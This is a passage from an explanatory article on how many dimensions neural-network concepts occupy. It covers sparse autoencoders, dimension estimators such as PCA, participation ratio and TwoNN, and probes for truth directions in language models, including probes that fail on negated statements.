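# The Dimensionality of Concepts in Neural Networks and Whether Sparse Dictionaries Can Adapt to It

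## What does it mean for a concept to have a dimension?

The dimension of a concept is the number of independent directions that a neural network uses to represent it. A network turns every input into lists of numbers, and researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one axis per number. Some properties of an input, such as the positive or negative tone of a film review, appear to move the point along a single line. Others do not fit on a line. Several language models, for example, represent the days of the week as points around a circle. The difference matters for interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute, because the field's standard tool for listing a network's concepts, the sparse autoencoder, builds everything out of single directions.

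### Concepts as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector per token, called the *activation*. In Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B, an activation has 4,096 entries. Vision models compute activations for image patches in much the same way. A *concept* is any property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as a language, a place, a grammatical gender, or a date. Most papers say "feature" instead, sometimes for the property and sometimes for the unit that detects it.

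The idea that a concept is a direction goes back to word vectors. The difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" is close to the difference between "woman" and "man", so adding that difference to "king" gives roughly "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised a general version of the claim, the *linear representation hypothesis*. Each concept has a fixed direction, and a coefficient gives the strength with which the concept is present:

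$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, and $a_i$ is its strength, which is zero when the concept is absent. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method and do not test it.

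The formula combines two separate claims, as Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first is that every concept takes up a single dimension. The second is that concepts behave linearly, which means that when two occur together their contributions add up, and that each contribution scales with the concept's intensity. Olah considers the second claim much more fundamental, because most interpretability work could adapt to multi-dimensional concepts with little change, whereas a failure of additivity would reopen many basic questions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, whose *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025) did most to draw attention to multi-dimensional concepts, accept this division. The circles they found are linear in the sense that each lies inside a small linear subspace, but that subspace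 has more than one dimension.

It is hard to say in general how far the one-dimensional claim holds. Lee and colleagues separate a strong form, that all concepts are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form has known counterexamples, while the weak form has many supporting cases but is almost impossible to refute. The paper adds that either form has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. The same is true of any claim about how many dimensions a concept has. In one of the paper's examples, a small model was trained on games of Othello. Linear probes, which predict a property from a weighted sum of an activation's entries, distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looks like evidence for a nonlinear representation. Accuracy reached 99% when the probes instead distinguished "my stone"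 from "your stone", so the model did have a direction, but for a different concept from the one first tested.

### More concepts than dimensions

A space with $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. A language model with 4,096 dimensions presumably represents far more than 4,096 properties of text, so it can't give each property its own perpendicular direction. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks solve this through *superposition*, using more directions than they have dimensions and keeping those directions nearly perpendicular.

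They demonstrated it in a toy network, whose equations *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) restates. The network squeezes a list $f$ of $M$ concept strengths into $N$ numbers, with $N$ smaller than $M$, and then tries to recover the list:

$$x = Wf, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}x + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The off-diagonal entries of $W^{\top}W$ measure how much the concepts interfere with one another. An entry of 0.1 means that one concept at full strength adds a tenth of full strength to the readout of another. If concepts are sparse, meaning that few occur at once, few of these errors add up, and a slightly negative bias $b$ can remove them. The trained network therefore packs more concepts into the same $N$ numbers when the input is sparser.

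The number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with $d$ if the allowed overlap between any two is fixed. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of concepts that can be stored still grows exponentially when a linear readout must be able to recover each one.

Evidence from trained models is less direct. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits their question of whether a test on activations alone could certify that a layer holds more concepts than dimensions. It concludes that the result depends on the initial list of concepts, the error tolerated and the kind of decoder allowed. Superposition is therefore best treated as a well-motivated working assumption, and sparse autoencoders rely on it.

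### Sparse autoencoders

The obvious place to look for concepts is in the single entries of an activation, the neurons. These tend to respond to many unrelated things, as superposition would lead one to expect. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation as a combination of a few units drawn from a long learned list, or dictionary. The notation of Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, gives the encoder and the decoder as

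$$z = g(W^{\top}x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_d$$

The encoder computes one number $z_i$ for each learned unit, or *latent*. The decoder multiplies that number by the latent's own direction, column $i$ of $D$, which is called its *atom*, and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on using many latents, weighted by $\lambda$. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) justifies the penalty on the grounds that a whole dataset may involve many concepts, but a single sentence or image usually contains very few.

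SAE designs differ mainly in $g$, the activation rule. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It relies on the penalty, usually the sum of the latents' values, to keep most latents at zero. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each input, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.

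Two numbers describe the size of an SAE. The *width* is the number of latents in the dictionary, and the *active count*, or L0, is the number that are nonzero on a given input. The active count can vary between inputs under ReLU and JumpReLU, but under TopK the researcher fixes it in advance. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B. These had 32,768 latents, eight times the number of entries in the activation, and active counts of 64, 128 or 256. Even at 256, fewer than 1% of the latents contribute to a reconstruction.

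The SAE's reconstruction is $b_d + \sum_i z_i D_i$, where $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ and $D_i$ is its atom. Apart from the constant $b_d$, this is the formula of the linear representation hypothesis, with the latents' values as the strengths. If every concept were a single direction, the ideal SAE would have exactly one latent for each concept.

### Concepts that need several directions

Bhalla and colleagues extend the formula to concepts whose values vary over a curve or a surface. They call the result an *additive mixture of manifolds*, a manifold being a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional counterpart. An activation is still a sparse sum, but each term is now a point from a concept's own region of the space:

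$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present in the input, $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the manifold of concept $i$, $m_i$ is the point on that manifold for the concept's value in this input, and $f_i$ maps that point into the activation space. For a sentence about a warm Tuesday, one term might be a point on a weekday circle and another might be a point on a temperature curve.

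Single directions are the special case in which every manifold is a ray, a half-line that starts at the origin. Each point on a ray is a nonnegative multiple of a fixed vector, so $f_i(m_i) = a_i v_i$ and the sum reduces to the earlier one. Superposition also occurs in the general case. If concept $i$ needs $k_i$ directions, the concepts must share dimensions when the $k_i$ add up to more than $d$. In Llama 3.1 8B, 1,500 three-dimensional concepts would need 4,500 dimensions, more than the 4,096 available.

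Bhalla and colleagues use this formula to state definitions exactly, without claiming that real networks obey it. They admit that they use the word "manifold" partly by convention and partly in the hope that it is accurate, since nobody has shown that real representations are smooth in the strict mathematical sense.

According to Olah's second claim, a weaker presence of "Tuesday" should be the same vector, but shorter. Each point on a concept's manifold then defines its own ray, and changing the meaning from Tuesday to Wednesday changes the angle. If we include all strengths, a circle centred on the origin fills out into a disk. Engels and colleagues saw something close to this in their weekday data. One direction tracked intensity, and the circle's radius changed along it, so they thought of the whole shape as a cone.

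### Two ways to count

The word "dimension" can mean two different things. The *manifold dimension* of a shape is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A circle has manifold dimension one, because the angle $\theta$ is enough. The *subspace dimension* is the number of independent directions needed to contain the shape, which is two for a circle because its points $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ span a plane.

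| Shape | Manifold dimension | Subspace dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Line segment | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | 1 | 2 |
| Helix | 1 | 3 |
| Flat disk | 2 | 2 |
| Sphere (surface) | 2 | 3 |
| Torus (as Bhalla and colleagues embed it) | 2 | 4 |

The subspace dimension is always at least as large as the manifold dimension. The manifold dimension sets no upper limit on it, because a curve can keep bending into new directions. The subspace dimension also depends on the shape's position, because a circle in a plane that does not pass through the origin needs a third direction unless the decoder's constant $b_d$ supplies the offset.

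According to Bhalla and colleagues, the subspace dimension is the number of atoms an SAE needs for one fixed group to rebuild every point of the shape. An SAE can also cover the shape piece by piece, with each latent active only in its own small region, and the number of latents this takes depends on the manifold dimension.

Papers use different names for the subspace dimension and the manifold dimension. Hindupur and colleagues call the subspace dimension the "intrinsic dimension", so the days of the week have intrinsic dimension two. Bhalla and colleagues use "intrinsic dimension" for the manifold dimension, which is one for a circle, and call the subspace dimension the "embedding dimension". They also use "ambient dimension" for the manifold dimension in one definition and for the subspace dimension elsewhere in the paper. Readers comparing results across papers have to check which dimension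 each one reports.

### When two dimensions are more than two single ones

Engels and colleagues distinguish truly multi-dimensional concepts from collections of one-dimensional ones. Without this distinction, a sceptic could count the circle's horizontal and vertical coordinates as two separate concepts and keep the original hypothesis. Under their definition, a concept is *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that pass at least one of two tests. Otherwise the concept is *irreducible*, and Engels and colleagues count it as truly multi-dimensional.

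The first test is separability: the two parts are statistically independent, so that

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place. A place name brings up both, but you can infer little about one from the other, and nothing is lost by treating them as two concepts. The second test is whether the distribution is a mixture. It is a mixture if, in a share $w$ of the cases in which the concept is active, $b$ is constant and only $a$ varies, and these cases do not overlap with the rest. For example, if each dog breed has its own axis and a dog has only one breed, no two axes are active together, and the "concept" is a set of alternatives.

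Points spread evenly around a unit circle fail both tests. Their coordinates depend on each other: if the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one must be 0, and if the horizontal one is 0, the vertical one must be 1 or −1. Rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence, because a rotated circle is the same circle. No straight line contains a sizeable share of the points either, because a line crosses a circle at most twice.

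Real activations never satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace each test by a score. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations:

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b)$$

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero when they are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a thin band around some line, or around a plane or its counterpart in higher dimensions:

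$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,c}\; P\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\right)$$

Here $v$ and $c$ determine the position of the band, and $\epsilon$ sets its width relative to the typical distance of points from its centre. A high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$ together are evidence that the concept is irreducible.

Variance in many directions is not enough to show that a concept is multi-dimensional under this stricter definition. Any Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points has a set of axes along which its coordinates are independent. A concept whose activations form a Gaussian cloud in ten directions therefore has subspace dimension ten but still reduces to ten one-dimensional concepts.

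The scores also depend on the data. A corpus that mentions only Mondays and Thursdays yields two points, and two points always lie on a line. Even if all seven days are equally common and form a heptagon, a line can pass through two-sevenths of the points, so a perfect weekday circle still looks somewhat like a mixture. Values between the days would help, and Olah proposes such continuity as a separate criterion. If a network places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours one continuous concept over seven separate ones arranged in a ring. But he doubts that the question has a sharp answer, because any multi-dimensional concept can probably be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones.

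Engels and colleagues concede that their definition is purely statistical and that the degree of reducibility it gives may be subjective. They also considered a causal definition, based on the smallest subspace in which swapping one prompt's component for another's changes the output just as swapping the prompts would. They did not make it their main definition because it requires a chosen set of prompts and so cannot guide an open-ended search.

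"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" restates superposition in terms of irreducible concepts. It proposes that an activation is a sparse sum of low-dimensional concepts that lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The paper proves that the number of such subspaces can still grow exponentially with $d$, but in its lower bound the exponent is inversely proportional to the square of the concepts' dimension. Its upper bound is far higher, so it is unknown how much the maximum number of concepts actually falls as their dimension rises. If the maximum is close to the lower bound, training should push networks to store each concept in as few dimensions as possible.

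### Two unknowns for a dictionary

An SAE whose latents have one direction each can still represent a concept with several dimensions by using several latents. To do this well, training has to determine how many directions each concept needs and which latents belong to the same concept. The training loss consists of the total reconstruction error and a penalty on each latent separately, so it has no term for either.

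Hindupur and colleagues argue that the number of directions varies between concepts, a property they call *heterogeneity*. This matters because activations that carry the same number of concepts can need different numbers of atoms. An activation that carries three one-dimensional concepts needs three atoms, while one that carries concepts of dimension one, two and five needs eight.

The grouping is uncertain even for a single circle, because any two independent directions in a plane span it and none of these pairs is special. A latent's value also cannot be negative, so two latents can represent only a wedge of the plane, and a circle around the origin lies mostly outside it. Engels and colleagues trained small SAEs on such a circle. With two latents, the SAE used its bias to shift the circle into this wedge, and both latents were active on every point. With ten, the atoms spread out around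 the circle, only some of them were active at any one point, and no arrangement was more natural than the others. The ten-latent result is a simple case of *feature splitting*, in which one concept is spread over several latents that are each active for only part of it.

A trained SAE does not indicate which latents together span a concept. Bhalla and colleagues point out that similarity between atoms is not a reliable guide, since the atoms that span a concept's subspace may be almost perpendicular to one another. The remaining evidence is which latents are active on the same inputs, but this is ambiguous because two latents that are often active together may span one concept or represent two concepts that often appear in the same texts.

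## How is a concept's dimension measured?

To measure a concept's dimension, researchers usually write prompts in which the concept takes many values, such as sentences that mention different days. They record one activation per prompt, at a fixed layer and token position, producing a cloud of points. Statistical estimators describe the cloud's shape using the variance along its directions or the distances between neighbouring points. Functional measures test which directions a probe can read the concept from, or which ones affect the network's output. These methods measure different properties and can give dimensions from one to six for the same concept.

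### A curve in six directions

Take a made-up concept whose value is an angle $\theta$, such as the time of year. As $\theta$ goes round once, the activation traces a closed curve made of three loops in three perpendicular planes:

$$m(\theta) = \left(\sqrt{0.60}\,(\cos\theta, \sin\theta),\; \sqrt{0.25}\,(\cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta),\; \sqrt{0.15}\,(\cos 3\theta, \sin 3\theta)\right)$$

Each loop is a Fourier mode. The point goes round the first plane once, the second plane twice and the third plane three times. If all angles are equally common, a sine or cosine has variance ½, so the variances along the six axes are

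$$0.30,\quad 0.30,\quad 0.125,\quad 0.125,\quad 0.075,\quad 0.075$$

The three modes carry 60, 25 and 15% of the total variance, which is 1. The manifold dimension is one, because $\theta$ alone locates any point. The subspace dimension is six, because no smaller subspace contains the curve. Real networks have similar shapes. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found a concept for the orientation of curved lines in the image classifier InceptionV1 whose first three modes carry 59, 18 and 12% of the variance.

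### Counting directions by variance

Let each row of a matrix $X$ be the activation for one of $M$ prompts, minus the average activation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the cloud's principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered from most to least variance. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of the covariance matrix $X^{\top}X/M$. In the example, the eigenvalues are the six numbers above.

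The simplest estimate is the number of components needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance. Here the running totals are 0.30, 0.60, 0.725, 0.85, 0.925 and 1, so a threshold of 80% gives four components, 90% gives five and 95% gives six. The data do not determine the threshold, and *Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation of Submanifolds in Rd* calls choosing which eigenvalues to treat as dominant a typical problem of PCA. The PCA count approximates the subspace dimension. PCA applied to a whole dataset fails to estimate the manifold dimension of curved shapes, an objection Levina and Bickel (2004) raise in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*.

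The participation ratio avoids a threshold:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1^2}{2\,(0.30^2 + 0.125^2 + 0.075^2)} = \frac{1}{0.2225} \approx 4.5$$

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the participation ratio as a soft count of the covariance matrix's nonzero eigenvalues. If $D$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio equals $D$. Adding a direction with a tiny variance barely changes the ratio but raises the exact rank by one. The ratio never exceeds the dimension of the subspace the data span, and it is lower whenever the variances within that subspace are unequal.

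The stable rank divides the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of all squared entries, by the squared spectral norm, which is the largest squared singular value:

$$\mathrm{srank}(X) = \frac{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_1} = \frac{1}{0.30} \approx 3.3$$

Rudelson and Vershynin (2007) call the stable rank the "numerical rank" in *Sampling from large matrices*. According to *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015), it lies between one and the true rank and changes continuously with the matrix, which makes it convenient for numerical work. Its weakness is that it depends on the largest eigenvalue. Suppose a concept has variance 1 along one direction and 0.1 along each of nine others. Its stable rank is 1.9 and its participation ratio is 3.3, although it spans ten directions and 47% of its variance lies outside the strongest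 one.

The stable rank also depends on which matrix we use. If we replace $X$ with the covariance matrix, the formula squares the eigenvalues, and the example gives $0.2225/0.30^2 \approx 2.5$. The covariance version always gives the same value or a lower one. Fel and colleagues report mean stable ranks between two and four for concepts in a vision model, but they refer to the code in their main text and to its covariance in an appendix.

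### Counting coordinates from neighbours

If we double the radius around a point on a line, we find about twice as many neighbours. On a surface we find about four times as many, and on an $m$-dimensional shape about $2^m$ times as many. Nearest-neighbour estimators infer $m$ from this growth, so they estimate the manifold dimension.

Levina and Bickel assume that the density of points is constant in a small ball around each point $x$. If $T_j(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the maximum likelihood estimate is

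$$\hat m_k(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

They average it over all points and over values of $k$ from 10 to 20. TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, needs only two neighbours. It uses the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ of their distances, and the share of points with a ratio below $\mu$ should be

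$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}$$

The density cancels out of this formula, so it only has to be constant as far as the second neighbour. To estimate $d$, one sorts the observed ratios, plots $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$ and takes the slope of a straight line fitted through the origin. The method gave 2.01 for a two-dimensional sheet rolled into a spiral. Facco and colleagues leave out the largest 10% of ratios because a few extreme ones can spoil the fit. For one heavy-tailed dataset of dimension 20, the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest 10%.

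With many angles and no noise, both estimators should give a dimension of about one for the example curve. They would also give one for a plain circle, so they cannot show whether a concept needs two atoms or six.

These methods work less well in high dimensions. The formula for $F$ implies a median ratio of $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 on a curve and 1.41 on a surface, but 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.035 in twenty. Levina and Bickel found that their estimator and its competitors underestimate high dimensions because too few points fall inside a small ball. Hadfield reports in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) that TwoNN also underestimates on synthetic data, whereas Facco and colleagues found overestimates for Gaussian clouds and for cubes with sharp edges, so the direction of the error seems to depend on the data. Agreement between the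 two estimators, as in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), is only weak evidence that they are accurate, since both assume that density is locally constant.

Estimates based on neighbour distances also give weak directions more influence than estimates based on variance do. Levina and Bickel tested five-dimensional Gaussian clouds with equally correlated coordinates. At a correlation of 0.5, the participation ratio of such a cloud, which is computed from variances, is 2.5, but their neighbour-distance estimate did not drop until the correlation was very close to 1.

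Estimators that use distances to nearest neighbours have a further problem with concepts that have only a few values. The nearest neighbours of a "Tuesday" activation are probably other "Tuesday" activations from different sentences, so the estimate measures how the sentences vary, not how the days are arranged. The figures in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) may have this problem. The researchers took activations for months, weekdays and chemical elements from three language models, compressed them to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a nonlinear method, and grouped them into clusters. The average dimension within a cluster was between 2.6 and 3.8. Weekdays formed six to nine clusters, about one per day, so the estimate could easily describe the variation around each day.

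### What a probe can read and what the network uses

None of these statistics shows whether the network, or anything else, makes use of a direction. One functional measure restricts a linear probe to $k$ directions and raises $k$ until its accuracy stops improving. The answer depends on what the probe has to predict. To recover $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ from the example curve, it needs only the two directions of the first plane. Now suppose the concept has seven evenly spaced values, like the days of the week, and a least-squares probe must output 1 for Tuesday, at angle $\theta_T$, and 0 for every other day. The exact solution is

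$$\frac{1}{7} + \frac{2}{7}\left[\cos(\theta-\theta_T) + \cos 2(\theta-\theta_T) + \cos 3(\theta-\theta_T)\right]$$

This probe uses all three modes, and a set of seven such probes needs all six directions. If the Tuesday probe only has to outscore the other six on Tuesdays, the first plane is again enough.

Another measure is the number of directions researchers must remove before a probe can no longer decode the concept. They train a probe, project its direction out of every activation, train a new probe on the remainder, and repeat until accuracy falls to chance. For a concept with two values, removing only the direction between the two average activations reduces a least-squares linear probe to a constant guess. Repeated probing can take many more rounds because a trained probe's direction may differ from that one. A high count may therefore be due as much to the procedure as to the concept.

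A nonlinear probe can also succeed after linear ones have failed. If we remove the first plane of the example curve, no linear probe can recover $\cos\theta$, but the second mode still determines $\theta$ up to a half-turn and the third up to a third of a turn, and only one angle fits both. If we remove the second plane as well, three candidate angles remain. A sufficiently flexible probe can recover some information about the angle until all six directions have been removed.

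Probes show that information is present, which does not mean that the network uses it. Interventions test this more directly. Researchers run the network on prompt A, replace part of its activation with the corresponding part from prompt B, and let the later layers continue:

$$x' = x_A + P_V(x_B - x_A)$$

Here $P_V$ projects onto the subspace $V$. The causal count is the dimension of the smallest $V$ that works as well as a full swap, as in the causal definition that Engels and colleagues considered. A change in behaviour after adding a single vector is weaker evidence, because moving the activation along one dimension of a five-dimensional concept can also change behaviour. Even a successful swap shows only that the subspace can control the output, since the modified activation may be one the network never produces on its own.

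A causal count can be lower or higher than a count based on variance. If later layers use only the first plane of the example curve, the causal count is two, and 40% of the variance has no effect on the output. The causal count can be higher when later layers amplify a direction with little variance. A direction with standard deviation 0.1 and a weight of 10 contributes as much variation to the next layer as one with standard deviation 1 and a weight of 1, but has a hundredth of the variance.

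Fel and colleagues rounded the activations of the vision model DINOv3 more and more coarsely and passed them to fixed linear probes. Classification and segmentation performance barely fell as long as the rounded activations explained about 80% of the original variance, while depth estimation needed about 90% to retain 95% of its accuracy. The right variance threshold depends on the task. Rounding disturbs every direction, however, so the experiment does not test whether directions that explain little variance matter. Fel and colleagues argue that a direction should count only if it explains a large share of the variance, and that being readable by a probe is not enough. This rule helps avoid counting noise but could exclude weak directions that the network relies on.

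### Prompts, noise and centring

The choice of prompts limits the dimension that any estimator can measure. Inserting each of the seven days of the week into one fixed sentence gives seven distinct activations, which span at most six dimensions after centring. Comparing the average activations of two groups, such as true and false statements, always gives one dimension, even if the network represents the concept in more.

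Varied prompts remove this limit but introduce other concepts. If the sentences about Saturday and Sunday mostly describe leisure, the cloud of activations includes the network's representation of leisure. Averaging the activations for each day reduces unrelated variation but doesn't remove this correlation, so the prompts have to mention leisure equally often for every day. Projecting out a "leisure" direction is riskier, because the network may use the same direction to distinguish weekends from working days.

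A network normally computes the same activation each time it reads the same text, so "noise" here mostly means everything the text expresses besides the concept. The table shows how the estimates for the example curve change when we add faint noise, with variance 0.0001 along each of 4,096 axes. It also shows how they change when we add a constant offset of squared length 4, perpendicular to the curve, and do not subtract the average.

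| Measure | Curve alone | With faint noise | With offset, uncentred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.25 |
| Participation ratio | 4.5 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| Components for 95% of variance | 6 | about 3,400 | 5 |

The noise is negligible along any one axis but makes up 29% of the total variance, so the PCA count has to include thousands of noise directions to reach 95%. The result of a nearest-neighbour estimator depends on how densely the points lie. Facco and colleagues tested TwoNN on points from a plane with slight noise in 20 directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave a dimension of two, while larger samples gave a higher dimension because the neighbours were then close enough for the noise to matter. Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on subsamples of different sizes and looking for a range of sizes over which it stays constant. *Distributional Results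 for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours, which makes it more robust to noise and gives an estimate for each distance scale.

One can also use an artificial baseline to test whether noise explains a concept's weak directions. Fel and colleagues took an input with only the first mode, added noise as strong as the remaining variation, and passed it through the same trained unit that had found the curve concept. The second and third modes then carried 0.04% of the variance each, compared with 18.3% and 12.0% in the real responses, so noise cannot explain the real modes.

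Centring a concept's activations, by subtracting their average, shows how many directions its values differ in, but it can undercount the atoms an SAE needs. The SAE must also rebuild the average, and its constant $b_d$ can't do this for every concept because all concepts share it. A curve with six directions after centring may therefore need seven atoms.

Small samples lower the participation ratio. Chun and colleagues derive an approximation for large dimensions and sample sizes, where $P$ is the number of inputs, $Q$ the number of recorded neurons and $\gamma$ the true value:

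$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{naive}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

In an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron, so only the number of inputs causes bias. A true value of 50 would then be measured as about 33 with 100 prompts and about 48 with 1,000. Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out terms in which the same input or neuron occurs twice. Their method can also correct for noise if there are two recordings for each input. With a language model, two different sentences about the same day could provide the two recordings if their other content is unrelated.

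### One concept or a whole layer

Many published dimensions describe all of a layer's activations rather than a single concept. For example, a layer could have 1,000 one-dimensional concepts in perpendicular directions, all equally common and equally strong, with ten active on any input. The layer's participation ratio would be about 1,000, because the whole dataset uses all the directions. The manifold dimension near any one activation would be ten, because only the strengths of the ten active concepts can vary there. But a nearest-neighbour estimator could recover this value only if the dataset contained many inputs with the same ten active concepts, and there are more than $10^{23}$ possible sets of ten. *Twins* (2026) reports a TwoNN estimate of about 15 for the 768-dimensional features of the image model SigLIP, but we can't determine the number of concepts or their dimensions from it.

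Whole-layer dimensions also change with depth. Using his own estimator, Hadfield found that the dimension falls through the layers of BERT-base and a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Ansuini and colleagues had earlier found that it rises and then falls in trained networks. A single concept's dimension may change with depth too, since a network can compute the concept in one layer and discard it in another. An estimate from one layer therefore can't be assumed to hold in the next.

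The measured dimension also depends on position in the text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) took activations at the same token position in many texts, rescaled each to length one, and computed the inverse of the average squared cosine similarity between activations from different texts. If the activations are spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, the average is $1/k$ and the measure equals $k$. This is a participation ratio without centring, so a large shared offset would lower it, as in the table. They chose this measure because the established estimators they tried required too much computation or saturated, and they found that it increases with token position.

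## Are truth, refusal and role-play single directions?

Measurements don't fit well with the idea that truth is one-dimensional and role-play is high-dimensional. Truth is the usual example of a one-dimensional concept because a factual statement is either true or false, so a network could record the answer on a single axis. But truth needs a second direction when some statements contain the word "not", and it may need more when the data include several kinds of lying. Role-play might seem to need many directions because a language model can play hundreds of characters who differ in many ways. It spans from two to more than twenty, but many of these directions may belong to separate concepts that share a name.

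### The early case for one direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a truth direction in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used simple statements built from templates, such as statements placing a city in a country ("The city of [city] is in [country]"), translations of Spanish words, and comparisons between two numbers. They copied activations from the model's run on a true statement into its run on a false one and checked whether its true-or-false answer changed. The end of the statement, including the final punctuation mark, was among the positions that affected the answer, so they recorded activations at that mark.

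In the two larger models, the true and false statements in a dataset formed separate groups along the first two principal components. Probes also transferred between very different topics. For example, a probe trained only on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than") classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy.

One objection is that the models may represent how probable a sentence is rather than whether it is true. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets in which true statements tend to be improbable, such as negated statements about cities. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the 70B model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though that makes the statement false.

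They also moved activations along the vector from the average false statement to the average true one. A score of 0 means that this changed nothing, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13B model, adding a vector learned from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 on false Spanish translations, and subtracting it scored 0.97 on true ones. But the vector between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the same tests, so part of the effect may have little to do with truth.

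The difference between two averages is always a single vector, so none of these results shows that truth has only one dimension. Showing that would require different datasets to give the same vector. Marks and Tegmark found that the vectors often aligned, but not always. In the 13B model, the directions separating true from false statements were opposite for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, while in the 70B model they were the same. For city statements and their negations, the 13B model's directions were opposite in early layers, nearly perpendicular a little later, and similar in later layers.

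### Why a probe fails on negated statements

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the problem with negations by using two directions. They took six topics, wrote each statement with and without "not", and approximated the activation of a statement from dataset $i$ as

$$\hat a = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the dataset's average activation, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does the same for affirmative statements, but with negated statements it is reversed and points towards the false ones.

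Subtracting the average false statement from the average true one gives $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish $t_G$ from $t_P$, because the two always occur together, so it learns roughly their sum. Along that sum, the gap between true and false negated statements is

$$2\,(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = 2\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right)$$

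If the two vectors are equally long, the gap is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If $t_P$ is longer, the gap is negative and the probe classifies true negated statements as false.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found that an axis fitted to affirmative statements in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B usually scored false negated statements higher than true ones. Its AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, was 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, where chance is 0.5. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. If those two directions are equally long, $t_P$ is about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$ in this model.

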